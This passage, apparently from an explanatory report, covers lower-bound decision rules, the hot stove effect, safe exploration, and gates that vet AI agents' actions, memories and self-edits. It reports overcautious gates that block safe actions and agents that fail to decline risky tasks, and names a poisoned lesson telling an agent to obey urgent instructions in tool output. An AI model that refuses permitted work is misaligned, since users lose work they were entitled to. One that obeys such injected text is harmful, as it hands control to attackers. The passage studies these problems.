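The correction depends heavily on ε, which the designer has to choose. D is never smaller than the estimated gain, and the lower bound on the gain is always below that estimate, so if ε is 1 or more, the corrected bound is negative for every change, however good. If ε is too small, the correction doesn't cover the shift. Sengupta acknowledges that the system can't estimate ε with a guarantee while it is running, and leaves open whether the system as a whole is safe. The gate also accepts changes whose corrected bounds are slightly below zero, so small losses could accumulate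 as they do in bio-creep. Cai and colleagues correct for users' responses to an update, but their method also needs a limit on the response before the update goes into use.

Sengupta tested the system on 52 software bugs with a strong language model. The agent fixed 29 bugs with all the self-improvement methods switched off, and 36 with only this gate and its proposals switched on. According to the log, the gate did not accept a single edit, so the agent was still running the original configuration, and Sengupta attributes the higher score to chance. The gate was also slow, at about 90 minutes per round compared with 7 for the other controllers combined, and Sengupta left it out of the full system.

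## What does the agent fail to learn about the actions it refuses?

Cai and colleagues discovered that their rule had wrongly rejected the modification when they tested it further, but an agent often can't test an action it has refused. When a firm orders from a supplier, it learns how well the supplier delivers, and when a bank makes a loan, it learns whether the applicant repays. Feedback is called one-sided when only the actions the agent takes produce data.

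### Which mistakes the agent discovers

Suppose the firm has tried two new suppliers for a month each, and they sell different products. It needs ten orders of each product a month. Supplier A truly saves 2 dollars per order, and Supplier B truly costs 2 dollars more per order. The average saving per order measured over a month has a standard error of 1.5 dollars. The firm follows the estimate rule, so it orders from a supplier next month if that supplier's average saving so far is positive.

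| | A's result | A's average | Next month | B's result | B's average | Next month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trial | −0.5 | −0.5 | Refuse | +1.0 | +1.0 | Order |
| Month 1 | none | −0.5 | Refuse | −0.6 | +0.2 | Order |
| Month 2 | none | −0.5 | Refuse | −2.8 | −0.8 | Refuse |
| Month 3 | none | −0.5 | Refuse | none | −0.8 | Refuse |

Both trials were misleading. The firm discovers its mistake about B from the orders after two months, at an expected cost of 40 dollars. The mistake about A costs 20 dollars a month, or 2,400 dollars over ten years, and never ends because no new result will change the average.

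A supplier like A has a 9% chance of a negative trial average, so the firm's expected loss from refusing such suppliers is at least 1.80 dollars a month, and the total grows in proportion to the number of months. For a supplier like B, the expected loss after the trial is less than 3 dollars in total, however long the firm stays in business, because the chance that B's average is still positive falls from 9% after the trial to 3% a month later and 1% a month after that.

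The 95% rule makes the imbalance worse. The firm can refuse a good supplier even without an unlucky trial, because an estimate equal to the true saving of 2.0 gives a lower bound of −0.47. The firm refuses A after 62% of trials, at an expected loss of about 12 dollars a month, while B costs it about 3 cents in total. An anytime-valid bound doesn't help, because it can't rise without new data either.

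### The hot stove effect

Psychologists and organisation theorists call this problem the hot stove effect. *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect* traces the idea to Mark Twain, who observed that a cat that has jumped on a hot stove will never jump on a stove again, even a cold one. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, used the effect to explain why people and organisations seem to dislike risk and change. Anyone who repeats what has worked will tend to avoid options that at first looked worse than they are, even without being averse to risk. This bias affects risky and new options most. Adapting more slowly or less precisely reduces it, but also makes people persist longer with options that are poor.

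The agent doesn't have to avoid an option completely for this to happen. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, considers a learner who observes an option k times, then takes h more observations if the average so far is above the true mean and only l more if it is below. The final average differs from the true mean by

−σ√k·(h − l) / (√(2π)·(k + l)(k + h))

on average, where σ is the standard deviation of one observation and the observations are normal. With k = 2, h = 10 and l = 1, the bias is −0.14σ, and about 59% of learners end up with an average that is too low. If savings on single orders have a standard deviation of 4.7 dollars, that is an underestimate of about 67 cents per order.

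Later data dilute a good first impression more than a bad one. Suppose the true mean is zero and the agent starts with two observations. If they average +1, the agent collects ten more, and the expected final average falls to 1/6. If they average −1, it collects only one more, and the expected final average is still −2/3.

An agent that updates its beliefs correctly still has this problem. Denrell shows that a Bayesian learner's beliefs are right on average over many options, but that with normal distributions, and if good first impressions lead to more data, more than half of such learners end up with beliefs below the prior mean. The minority above it are further from it on average. To do better, the agent has to collect data that its current beliefs would lead it to skip.

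### Apple tasting

Computer scientists have worked out how much extra data this takes. *Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning* (Helmbold, Littlestone and Long, 1992) studies a learner who accepts or rejects each item in a series and learns the right answer only after accepting, as someone sorting apples finds the bad ones by tasting them.

With one-sided feedback, a learner can discover its wrong rejections by accepting, with a small probability p, each item it would otherwise reject. Suppose it would make at most M mistakes with full feedback before learning the right rule. Because it discovers each wrong rejection only with probability p, it makes about M/p of them before learning the rule. Over T items, these random acceptances also add at most pT wrong acceptances on average. Choosing p = √(M/T) makes both numbers equal to √(MT). With M = 4 and T = 10,000, the learner accepts 2%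 of the items it would have rejected and expects at most about 400 mistakes, whereas a learner that never tested its rejections could make thousands.

This growth with √T is typical. *Apple Tasting* (2024) shows that when one of the rules under consideration classifies every item correctly, the best achievable number of mistakes must either stay below a constant, grow like √T, or grow like T. Except on some trivial tasks, all methods were randomised until *Deterministic Apple Tasting* gave a deterministic one, whose number of mistakes grows only slightly faster than √T.

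### Optimism when errors are cheap

If the agent loses little by trying an action, it can reverse the lower-bound rule and keep acting until an *upper* confidence bound falls below zero. In the supplier example, the anytime-valid bound needs 52 orders to separate an estimate of 2.0 or −2.0 from zero. The firm would therefore drop a supplier like B after roughly 52 orders, losing about 104 dollars. The probability that it would ever drop a supplier like A is at most 5%, compared with at least 62% under the 95% rule.

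When the agent has several options, the UCB method takes the one with the highest upper confidence bound. Each choice produces an observation that can correct the agent's optimism, which doesn't happen offline. Suppose the margin of error after m observations is √(L/m), where L depends on the confidence level and grows slowly with the number of rounds. An option that is worse than the best by Δ is then chosen at most 4L/Δ² + 1 times, because after that its upper bound is below the best option's value. The total loss from choosing it is at most 4L/Δ + Δ, which grows about as fast as L rather than in proportion to the number of rounds. If the gaps between options can be arbitrarily small, the worst-case regret over n rounds with K options is of order √(nKL).

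### Exploring within a loss allowance

UCB tries unfamiliar options heavily at the start, which a firm that needs steady income may not be able to afford. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, describe a website manager who wants to test new page designs but cannot lose more than 10% of revenue at any point. Their algorithm, Conservative UCB, requires total earnings to stay above a fixed share of what the default would have earned. In each round, the agent does the following:

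1. Find the option with the highest upper bound, as in UCB.
2. Add up the lower bounds of all the options chosen so far, including this one, and subtract the required earnings. The result is a lower bound on the remaining budget.
3. Take the option if this bound is zero or more. Otherwise take the default.

The agent applies a lower bound to its total performance instead of to each action. Suppose a firm earns 20 dollars per order with its present supplier and requires an average of at least 95% of that, or 19 dollars. Each order from the present supplier adds 1 dollar to a budget for trying others. If a new supplier's average profit could be as low as 10 dollars per order, a first trial order uses 9 dollars of that budget, so the firm can place one after nine orders from the present supplier.

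Trials become cheaper as data come in. If the estimated saving stays at 2.0, its anytime-valid lower bound rises above −1 after 24 orders. From then on, each order from the new supplier has a guaranteed profit of more than 19 dollars and adds to the budget. The firm can keep ordering from that supplier until the bound is positive, whereas under the lower-bound rule it would have stopped after the trial.

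With high probability, the algorithm meets the requirement in every round, and its regret is of order

√(nKL) + KL/(aμ₀),

where a is the share of earnings the agent may lose and μ₀ is the default's average reward. The first term is the regret of ordinary UCB, and the second is the price of the guarantee. A simpler plan is to use the default until the firm has saved enough to cover any later losses. That multiplies the whole first term by 1/(aμ₀), which is 20 if a is 0.1 and μ₀ is 0.5. Wu, Shariff and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can avoid the extra cost, apart from a logarithmic factor. In simulations with a 10% allowance and a default slightly worse than the best option, Conservative UCB eventually did nearly as well as UCB.

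This works only if the default has positive utility. Each use of the default adds aμ₀ to the budget, so if the agent measures utility relative to the default, μ₀ is zero and the budget never grows. The agent then can't try anything that might be worse than the default. To avoid this, the firm has to state its allowance as a share of total profit or as a sum of money. The allowance can't be zero if the agent is to learn, because, as *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes, a learning algorithm can't guarantee that it will never do worse than the baseline.

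### Exploring from known safe actions

Some agents can't offset a bad action against earlier good ones, for example when each action affects a patient. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, propose a method called SafeOpt that requires every single action to have a lower bound above a safety threshold. It avoids the usual deadlock by using what the agent learns from one action to judge similar ones:

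1. Start with a few actions that are known to be safe.
2. Treat another action as safe if the lower bound for some safe action, minus the most that safety could change over the distance between them, is still above the threshold.
3. Among the safe actions, try the most uncertain of those that might be the best or might show that further actions are safe.

The firm could use this to increase its orders from a new supplier that may deliver late if it gets too many. Suppose the lower bound on the saving is 1.50 dollars at ten orders a month, and the firm knows that each extra monthly order reduces the saving by at most 0.10 dollars. It can safely go up to 25 orders. If it finds a lower bound of 0.90 dollars at 25 orders, it can go up to 34.

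Sui and colleagues tested SafeOpt on film recommendation and on electrical stimulation of the spinal cord. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) extends the method to tuning robots and proves that the agent eventually explores every action it can reach safely and finds one close to the best among them. But it may never reach a better action outside that set. If the supplier loses the firm money at 50 to 70 orders a month and saves it a lot above that, the firm will stay below 50. *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2020) adds that SafeOpt aims to find the best reachable action, not to keep the loss small while searching.

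### When one error can cost too much

An optimistic agent relies on later gains to make up for early mistakes. Liaw and Plaut (2026), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study a setting where later gains may not be enough. In each round, the agent sees an input, such as a traffic situation, and either abstains, for a reward of zero, or commits to a policy it has already learned. It can gain at most 1 by committing but can lose any amount, and it gets data only when it commits. The policy does well on the most familiar input, and its reward changes by at most a fixed amount L per unit of distance between inputs.

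Suppose the true reward is 1 minus the distance from the familiar input. The distance always exceeds 1, exceeds 2 with probability 1/2, exceeds 4 with probability 1/4, and so on. Each doubling of the distance halves the probability but doubles the loss, so every range contributes about equally to the expected loss, which is therefore infinite. An agent that always commits in the first round, as standard algorithms do when they try every option once, has infinite expected regret from that round alone.

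Over T rounds, Liaw and Plaut's algorithm abstains on every input farther than ln T from the familiar one (13.8 for a million rounds). It divides the remaining region into small cubes and commits in each cube until an upper bound on the average reward there falls below zero, then abstains there permanently. The agent is therefore optimistic where a mistake can do only limited harm, and everywhere else it refuses without testing. Under the lower-bound rule, it would never commit in a cube without data, so it would never get data there.

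If inputs have n dimensions and arrive independently from a fixed distribution, the expected regret is of order

(L + σ²)·T^((n+1)/(n+2))·(ln T)^(n+1) + T·P(distance ≥ ln T),

where σ measures the noise in the rewards. Regret per round therefore tends to zero, but slowly. With one dimension, a million rounds and L + σ² = 1, the first term is about 1.9 million, ignoring constant factors. An agent that always abstained could lose at most 1 million. The guarantee describes how the loss grows in the very long run and says little about a million rounds.

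The second term is what the agent loses by never testing unfamiliar inputs. Liaw and Plaut prove that the agent can't always avoid this loss. If every input is at distance T, the policy might earn 1 each time or lose about L·T each time. An agent that always abstains forgoes a total of T in the first case, and an agent that commits even once loses about L·T in the second. The designer also has to give the algorithm the noise level, the number of rounds and L. Setting L too low lets the agent commit where it can lose more than expected.

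### How many labels must an agent keep buying?

Sometimes the agent gets data only when it declines to act. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard et al., 2026) studies a system that either accepts a language model's answer or sends the question to a human expert. The system learns whether the model was right only if it asks the expert. This reverses the hot stove effect. The system soon corrects an underestimate of the model's accuracy, but an overestimate can last forever.

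Here a lower confidence bound helps the agent learn. The system groups questions by how confident the model is and computes a lower bound on the model's accuracy in each group. It asks the expert whenever that bound is below a threshold, so it keeps collecting labels (the expert's verdicts) until it has good evidence that the model is reliable. If the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and 0.25 for an expert review, the threshold is 0.75. When experts are busy, the system lowers the threshold to account for the delay caused by sending them another question.

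If the model's accuracy in a group is below the threshold, the system should ask anyway and gets its labels at no extra cost. In the other groups it has to buy labels that it would not need if it knew the accuracy. Saketos and colleagues prove a lower limit on the long-run regret of any algorithm that performs well for every possible set of accuracies. With experts who answer at once, it implies that the system must buy about

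ln T / [h·ln(h/τ) + (1 − h)·ln((1 − h)/(1 − τ))]

such labels over T questions, where h is the model's accuracy in that group and τ is the threshold. Their algorithm reaches this limit. For h = 0.90 and τ = 0.75, the system needs about 159 labels for 100,000 questions and 191 for a million. If h is 0.80, it needs about 1,640 for 100,000, because the accuracy is harder to distinguish from the threshold. These figures are approximate, since the limit holds exactly only as T grows.

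The number of labels requested grows slowly but never stops growing. A system that requested a fixed number of labels and then relied on its conclusion would always have some chance of being wrong, and the resulting loss would grow in proportion to the number of questions.

In tests on two sets of mathematics problems and one of medical questions, the system measured confidence by how often the model gave the same answer in 20 attempts. On the mathematics problems, a system that simply trusted this score did about as well as the learning algorithm over 100,000 questions. On the medical questions, the score was a poor indicator of accuracy. Even when all 20 answers agreed, the two models tested were right only 79% and 68% of the time, and trusting the score led to 20 to 65 times the regret of the best learning method, a variant of the algorithm with less cautious bounds. This variant's regret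 was as little as a quarter of the original algorithm's. These results assume that the expert is always right.

### The value of information

Whether the agent should run a trial or ask a question depends on what it would do with the result. The value of information is the expected utility of deciding with the information minus the expected utility of the best decision without it.

Suppose the firm is considering a contract for 1,000 orders with an untested supplier. Its prior for the saving per order has a mean of −1 dollar and a standard deviation of 2, as in the earlier example of a moderately sceptical agent. Signing at once would lose 1,000 dollars on average, and refusing gains nothing. Ten trial orders would cost 10 dollars on average, but the firm could then choose to sign only if the supplier looked worthwhile. That choice is worth an average of 0.26 dollars per order, or about 260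 dollars for the contract. The trial therefore has an expected net gain of about 250 dollars, and its expected benefit exceeds its cost for any contract of at least 39 orders.

An agent that applied the lower-bound rule to the trial alone would refuse it, because the trial orders have a negative expected utility and their benefit comes from informing the later decision about the contract. An agent that ran the trial and then used the 95% rule to decide on the contract would gain only about 150 dollars, because it would turn down many good suppliers.

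Now suppose the trial gives the usual estimate of 2.0, with a 95% lower bound of −0.47. The expected saving is then 0.92 per order, with a standard deviation of 1.2. A consultant offers to find out the true saving for a fee of 100 dollars. The firm would refuse the contract if the saving turned out to be negative, so knowing it raises the expected gain from 0.92 to 1.07 per order.

| | Contract for 100 orders | Contract for 1,000 orders |
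|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 0 | 0 |
| Sign now | 92 | 920 |
| Ask, then decide | 7 | 973 |

The firm should ask the consultant about the larger contract and sign the smaller one without asking. Under the 95% rule, it would refuse both. A negative lower bound with a positive estimate is often a reason to look for more evidence, but the bound doesn't show whether the evidence is worth its price, because it doesn't depend on the number of orders or the consultant's fee. If the firm could cancel the contract at any time, it would have less reason to ask, because its first orders would provide some of the same information.

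The value of knowing the exact saving also depends on how likely it is to change the decision. If the trial had given an estimate of 6.0, the expected saving would be 3.48 per order, and the supplier would have about a 0.2% chance of being worse than the present one. Knowing the exact saving would then be worth about 65 cents for the whole contract of 1,000 orders.

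## How well does the rule work in automated systems?

A program that must decide within seconds whether to issue a refund or rewrite its own instructions often lacks the rough estimate of its information's accuracy that a firm has when it places trial orders or hires a consultant. The program can compute a trustworthy lower bound most easily when it has a large record of its own past decisions.

### Replacing a running policy

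In 2015 Philip Thomas, Georgios Theocharous and Mohammad Ghavamzadeh published an algorithm for high-confidence policy improvement. A policy here is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation, and its return is the total reward over one episode, such as a customer's visits to a website. The algorithm starts from episodes recorded under the running policy:

1. Divide the episodes into two parts.
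2. On the first part, search for a new policy that has a high estimated return and seems likely to pass the test below.
3. For each episode in the second part, divide the probability that the new policy would have taken the recorded actions by the probability that the old policy took them. Multiply the return by this ratio.
4. Compute a lower confidence bound on the average of the weighted returns. Adopt the new policy if the bound exceeds a chosen baseline, such as the old policy's return. Otherwise keep the old policy.

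An episode that would occur twice as often under the new policy as under the old one counts double, so the weighted average is an unbiased estimate for the new policy, even though that policy has never run. The agent searches for a policy on one set of data and tests it on another, which avoids the kind of overfitting seen earlier in the majority vote on coin tosses.

An agent that never runs the new policy needs a large amount of data to evaluate it. Suppose the old policy chooses between two actions with equal probability, and the new one takes the first action 90% of the time. Each step then multiplies the weight by 1.8 or 0.2, so the average squared weight grows by a factor of 1.64 per step. After ten steps it is 1.64¹⁰, or about 141. If returns are unrelated to the weights, the agent needs at least 141 times as many episodes as it would if it could run the new policy. For 20 steps the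 factor is nearly 20,000. If the new policy takes the first action only 60% of the time, the agent needs only about 1.5 times as many episodes over ten steps. Small changes therefore pass the test much more readily than large ones, even when the large ones are better.

Thomas and his co-authors tested the algorithm on a small grid world, a standard control problem in which a weak car must rock itself out of a valley, and a simulation of digital marketing built from real data. They compared three kinds of bound. A concentration inequality, which is valid for any returns within a known range, needed the most data. Student's t and the bootstrap (which resamples the data to estimate the error) needed much less. However, their guarantees are only approximate and can fail when the data contain rare large weights.

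### Lessons that an agent writes for itself

Language-model agents are programs in which a language model plans and carries out tasks by calling tools. Many write down lessons from past tasks to consult later. *When Should Agents Remember?* (Tang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) proposes a gate that treats each lesson as a hypothesis to test before the agent stores it. A useful lesson might be to select the round-trip option and fill in both dates before searching for a return flight. A harmful one might be to obey any urgent instruction in a tool's output.

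The gate runs the agent with and without the lesson on three sets of tasks. The first set has eight tasks on which the lesson should help, the second has 16 designed to expose cases where it does not apply, and the third has 16 old tasks that the agent already solves. The lesson must raise the average score on the first set by at least 3 points, fail on at most 5% of the second, and lower the average score on the third by no more than 1 point.

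In the theoretical version, a lower confidence bound on the gain must be at least 3 points, and upper confidence bounds on the two kinds of harm must be within their limits. This is the lower-bound rule with a cut-off above zero and two separate limits on harm. Tang and colleagues prove that if the final tests use fresh tasks, then with probability at least 1 − α, every lesson accepted from a given group of candidates truly meets all three requirements.

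In the experiments, however, the gate compared the measured averages with the limits and left out the confidence bounds. With the bounds, even a perfect lesson would have failed at these sample sizes. For α = 0.05 and only one candidate, the formula for the lower bound on the gain subtracts at least 2.46 from the average of eight results, although no gain can exceed 1. Zero failures on the 16 counterexamples give an upper bound of 31% on the failure rate, and the limit is 5%. Even the exact bound for pass/fail data is 17%, and it falls below 5% only after 59 tests without a failure.

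The formulas also give a rough estimate of how many tasks a real guarantee would require. The accepted lessons had an average gain of 10.8 points, failed on 1.3% of counterexamples and lowered scores on old tasks by 0.6 points. If scores are pass or fail, the lesson never turns a success into a failure on the tasks used to measure gain, and the gate considers three candidates and divides α equally among the three bounds, a lesson with those averages would need about 720 tasks to measure gain, 560 counterexamples and 10,000 old tasks, instead of 40 altogether. Most of these tasks are needed to distinguish a 0.6-point loss from the limit of 1 point.

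The gate that takes less compute still seems to have been useful. It accepted 104 of 380 candidates in one run. In the main comparison, 3.6% of accepted lessons lowered performance on separate tasks, compared with 10.6% when the gate left out the counterexamples and 9.4% when a language model judged the lessons instead. Success on WebArena, a set of web-browsing tasks, was 39.8% with the full gate and 37.4% without the counterexamples. These results are for the whole procedure and give no guarantee for any one lesson. For example, with pass/fail scores, a lesson that fails on 10% of counterexamples has a 19% chance of passing all 16.

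Tang and colleagues don't report how many good lessons the gate rejected, but judging by the sample sizes, it rejected some. With pass/fail scores, the gate rejects a lesson if it fails even one of the 32 tests for harm. A lesson that fails on 1% of both kinds of task is within both limits, but the gate would reject it 28% of the time. The system recovers some rejected lessons by narrowing their scope and testing them again. One lesson was to edit an existing calendar event whenever a request mentioned rescheduling. It gained 10.4 points but failed on 3 of the 16 counterexamples, such as requests to create a second event. After the system restricted it to requests that clearly ask to move a single existing event, the gain fell to 7.6 points and the failures disappeared. Without this step, success on WebArena dropped to 37.1%, so a large part of the benefit came from repairing lessons that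 a plain accept-or-reject rule would have discarded.

### Acting on a calibrated probability

A second kind of gate uses probabilities without confidence bounds. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) considers an agent that remembers facts from earlier sessions, such as a customer's address, which may be out of date. The gate estimates the probability that each fact behind a proposed action is wrong. It calibrates these estimates on past cases, so that about 20% of the facts given a 20% probability of error should be wrong.

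The agent may act only if its expected loss is at most a limit δ and no more than the expected loss from declining, and if the probability of a loss above δ is at most ε. Comparing the two expected losses is the expected-utility rule. The limit on the probability of a large loss resembles the separate harm guardrail of Bengio and colleagues, but it uses one calibrated model instead of the most pessimistic plausible theory. None of these conditions allows for error in the estimated probabilities, so an estimate of 3% leads to the same decision whether it is based on 30 past cases or 30,000.

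The gate can also pay to check a fact first, and it does so only if the answer could change its decision. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a stored address is wrong, that declining to ship costs $10, and that a check costs $1 and gives the right answer 90% of the time. If the check confirms the address, the chance of error falls to 2.7%. If it contradicts the address, the chance rises to 69%. The best decision depends on what the firm would lose by shipping to the wrong place:

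- Below $20, the agent should ship without checking.
- Between $20 and $320, it should check, then ship only if the check confirms the address.
- Above $320, it should decline without checking, because the remaining 2.7% risk leaves too little to gain from a confirmation.

The agent's evidence about the address is the same in all three cases. The required confidence rises with the stakes, as Hill recommended, but here it rises because the agent weighs expected losses. In a test with the memory held fixed, the gate checked 0%, 16% and 63% of cases as the possible loss rose from low to high. When the possible loss was highest, the agent never carried out a harmful action with this gate, but did so 64% of the time with a version that ignored the size of the loss.

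Wang and colleagues tested the gate in two simulated environments, ToolSandbox (phone-like tools) and AppWorld (everyday apps), and made some of the stored facts in both false. The table shows the share of safe actions the agent carried out, the share of cases with a harmful action, the average cost of checks and the share of completed tasks.

| Environment | Policy | Safe actions carried out | Harmful actions | Cost of checks | Tasks completed |
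|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolSandbox | Always act | 100% | 66.7% | 0 | 68.2% |
| | Check everything | 100% | 23.7% | 1.98 | 74.6% |
| | Gate | 100% | 0% | 1.22 | 73.9% |
| AppWorld | Always act | 100% | 18.9% | 0 | 35.5% |
| | Check everything | 54.7% | 6.3% | 5.60 | 11.0% |
| | Gate | 70.5% | 7.9% | 2.09 | 28.0% |

A task can count as completed even if an action did harm, so a policy's completion and harm rates can add up to more than 100%. In 600 ToolSandbox scenarios, each run three times, the gate blocked no safe actions and let through no harmful ones. If the scenarios are independent and typical of what the agent will meet, the exact 95% upper bound on the rate of harmful actions getting past the gate is about 0.5%. But 7% of episodes ended in harm if we also count mistakes outside the gate's control, such as misreading the user's intention.

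The result depended on how many checks the gate planned at a time. When it planned one, it carried out only 17% of safe actions in a development test, because often no single check could change the decision but two together could. Planning two checks together raised the share to 100%. An agent with good probabilities can therefore still be far too cautious if it misjudges the value of information.

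In AppWorld, a simpler version of the gate with recalibrated probabilities blocked about 30% of safe actions. Over 200 episodes, it reduced harmful episodes from 39 to 20 but also reduced completed tasks from 71 to 56. Ignoring the resources used by the checks, the gate is worth having if a harmful episode is at least 0.8 times as bad as a completed task is good. That threshold is easy to meet where errors are serious, but the sample is small and these figures are very uncertain.

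The gate also depends on identifying the facts behind an action, because accurate probabilities for the listed facts don't help if the important one is missing. For tools in unfamiliar domains, it missed about 8% of the critical facts and allowed harmful actions in 15% of cases.

### Penalties and rankings without a scale

Other systems allow for uncertainty by subtracting a penalty whose size has no probabilistic meaning. Tang and colleagues use one in their analyses, though not in the gate itself. They add κ/√n to the failure rate measured on n counterexamples, where κ is a constant that the designer chooses. If no test fails, κ = 0.68 gives 17% for 16 tests, the same as the exact 95% upper bound. For four tests it gives 34%, compared with an exact bound of 53%, and for 59 tests it gives 9%, compared with 5%. A fixed κ is therefore too lenient in small samples and too strict in large ones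 if the aim is to keep an error level of 5%. The penalty may still work well in practice, but the designer has to check that by experiment.

A score can also rank actions by trustworthiness without giving a probability for any of them. *Proxy Confidence* (Zhao, Pandey and Misra, 2026) proposes this for agents built on commercial models that hide their internal probabilities. A small open model receives the same request as the agent, along with the agent's proposed tool call. In the simplest version, the open model is prompted to say whether the call is correct, and the score is the probability it assigns to "yes". Other versions use the probability the open model assigns to each value in the call, such as a date or an amount, given the request.

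The usual measure of a ranking is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct action scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 for a useless score and 1 for a perfect one. In a test on 139 difficult programming answers, which used a larger open model, the other model's verdict had an AUROC of 0.825, compared with 0.598 for the agent's own stated confidence. Across five other datasets, its average advantage over stated confidence was only 0.022. The method also fails where the usual mistake is to leave out a necessary action, because it can only score calls that the agent proposes.

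Another common score is agreement among repeated answers, which Saketos and colleagues used to decide when to consult an expert. Agreement works poorly for agents that nearly always repeat themselves. Zhao and colleagues tested two agents that gave the same call in about 95% of repeated attempts. For these agents, agreement had an AUROC of 0.57 to 0.62, compared with 0.72 to 0.77 for a surrogate score. For agents whose answers varied more, agreement did about as well as the surrogate.

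A firm can turn such a ranking into a lower-bound rule if it has labelled cases. Suppose a correct refund is worth $1 and a wrong one costs $19, so issuing refunds is worthwhile only if more than 95% are correct. The firm fixes a minimum score, collects new cases that exceed it and has someone check them. If the first 59 are all correct, the 95% lower bound on accuracy is just above 95%, and the firm can let the agent issue refunds that score above the minimum. The bound applies to the average accuracy of these refunds, not to each one, and it is valid only under the usual conditions.

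### Can agents judge their own chances?

Labelled cases are often scarce, so it would be convenient if an agent could report how likely it is to succeed. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trains a fairly small language model to do this. At each step, the model states a probability c that the whole task will succeed. When the task ends, the model receives a reward of 1 − (c − Y)², where Y is 1 for success and 0 for failure. If the true chance of success is p, the average reward is

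1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)²,

which is highest when c equals p. With a true chance of 30%, for example, the average reward is 0.79 for stating 30% and 0.43 for stating 90%.

Before training, the stated confidence was almost useless, with an AUROC between 0.46 and 0.58 in three text-based environments (0.5 is chance). Training on recorded episodes raised the AUROC to between 0.68 and 0.85. But a simple formula using only the number of steps taken and the length of the output reached 0.79 to 0.86 and beat the trained model in two of the three environments. The model had probably learned partly that long episodes tend to end badly.

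When the agent trained on its own live episodes in one environment, its calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate, fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. With an error of 0.10, an agent that says 85% might succeed only 75% of the time. If acting is worthwhile only above 80%, that agent would act when it shouldn't. Hathidara also finds that the agent learned mainly to recognise at the first step which tasks it would fail. It was less able to tell successful from unsuccessful attempts at the same task, so its confidence is more useful for deciding whether to start a task than whether to continue.

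Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, reach a similar conclusion from a survey of the field and experiments with four models on tasks of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the number of steps taken. Combining all the steps in one calibration figure also hid overconfidence late in a task, because earlier underconfidence can cancel it out. The researchers recommend measuring calibration separately at several points in a task.

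Agents also have difficulty acting on warnings they have already seen. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the agent should carry out one task and decline the other, which differs by a single change such as a missing detail, a broken tool or conflicting records. The agents were right on 81% of the tasks they should have carried out but on only 59% of those they should have declined. The best model handled both tasks correctly in 59.5% of pairs. When the problem came to light only during the task, 74% of the failures to decline happened after the agent had received the evidence in a tool's output. The agents were also no more likely to decline tasks that would change something, such as sending an email, than tasks that only required a report.

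The study dates from May 2026, and later models may do better. Among the models it covers, though, newer Claude and Gemini models had become better at declining, while newer GPT-5 and DeepSeek models had become better at acting but worse at declining.

The two best models also made different mistakes. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right on 90.5% of the tasks it should have carried out and 65.4% of those it should have declined. Claude Opus 4.7 was right on 76.5% and 79.0%, respectively. If half of all tasks should be declined, the two models do about equally well when both kinds of mistake are equally bad. If only one task in ten should be declined, Claude, the more cautious model, is better only when failing to decline is more than about nine times as bad as failing to act.

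These studies give little reason to use an agent's own confidence as the rule's lower bound. That confidence can help rank actions or choose which ones to check, but a valid bound has to come from recorded outcomes on similar tasks.

### From single steps to a whole task

Even perfectly calibrated confidence in each step would not determine the chance that a whole task succeeds. Lin and colleagues illustrate this with a task of two steps that both depend on the same coin flip. If both steps succeed on heads, each has a 50% chance of success and so does the task. If one succeeds on heads and the other on tails, each step still has a 50% chance, but the task always fails. Multiplying the two probabilities gives 25% in both cases.

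The range can be wide in longer tasks. Suppose a task has ten steps, each succeeds 95% of the time, and any failure ruins the task. The chance of completing it is 60% if failures are independent, 95% if they always occur together, and 50% if no two ever occur together. An agent that doesn't know how the failures are related can guarantee only a 50% chance of success. With 20 such steps, it can't guarantee any chance of success. An agent that can notice and repair its mistakes may do better.

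A gate that approves each action at 95% confidence doesn't make a long task 95% safe. To guarantee a 95% success rate over ten steps by checking each step separately, every step would have to succeed at least 99.5% of the time. Showing this for all ten kinds of step, with 95% confidence overall, takes about 1,060 trials of each kind without a failure. Testing the whole task instead takes only 59 complete runs without a failure. But the result applies only to tasks like those tested, and an agent that plans a new sequence of steps for each request may have no record of complete runs.

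### When declining is expensive

An agent that declines every action does no harm by acting, so a useless safety gate can get excellent test results. Wang and colleagues therefore report the share of safe actions that are carried out, and note that needless refusals burden users with legitimate requests.

In many systems, an agent that declines to act asks a person instead. Zhao and colleagues found that when people reviewed the half of an agent's calls with the lowest scores, accuracy among the rest rose by 5 to 30 percentage points. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 calls, 80% of them correct, and accuracy in the unreviewed half is 90%. That half contains 500 of the 2,000 mistakes, so reviewing the other 5,000 calls prevents 1,500 mistakes if reviewers correct every error. At $2 per review, the reviews save money when a mistake costs more than $6.67. Reviewing 5,000 random calls would prevent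 about 1,000 mistakes, and the break-even cost would be $10 per mistake.

This calculation shows whether reviewing half the calls is better than reviewing none, but not how many calls the firm should review. If a mistake costs $20, the firm should send a call to a reviewer whenever the chance of a mistake is above 10%. A ranking alone doesn't show which calls are above 10%, so the firm needs scores that are at least roughly calibrated.

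Waiting can also do harm. In the supplier example, the agent stays with its present supplier because the 95% lower bound is −0.47. If that supplier starts to deliver late, and each late order costs the firm 50 cents that the estimate leaves out, including this loss raises the lower bound to +0.03 and the agent switches. The lower-bound rule can therefore handle a harmful default, but if the designer doesn't count avoiding that harm as part of the utility of acting, the agent will keep waiting even when waiting is harmful.

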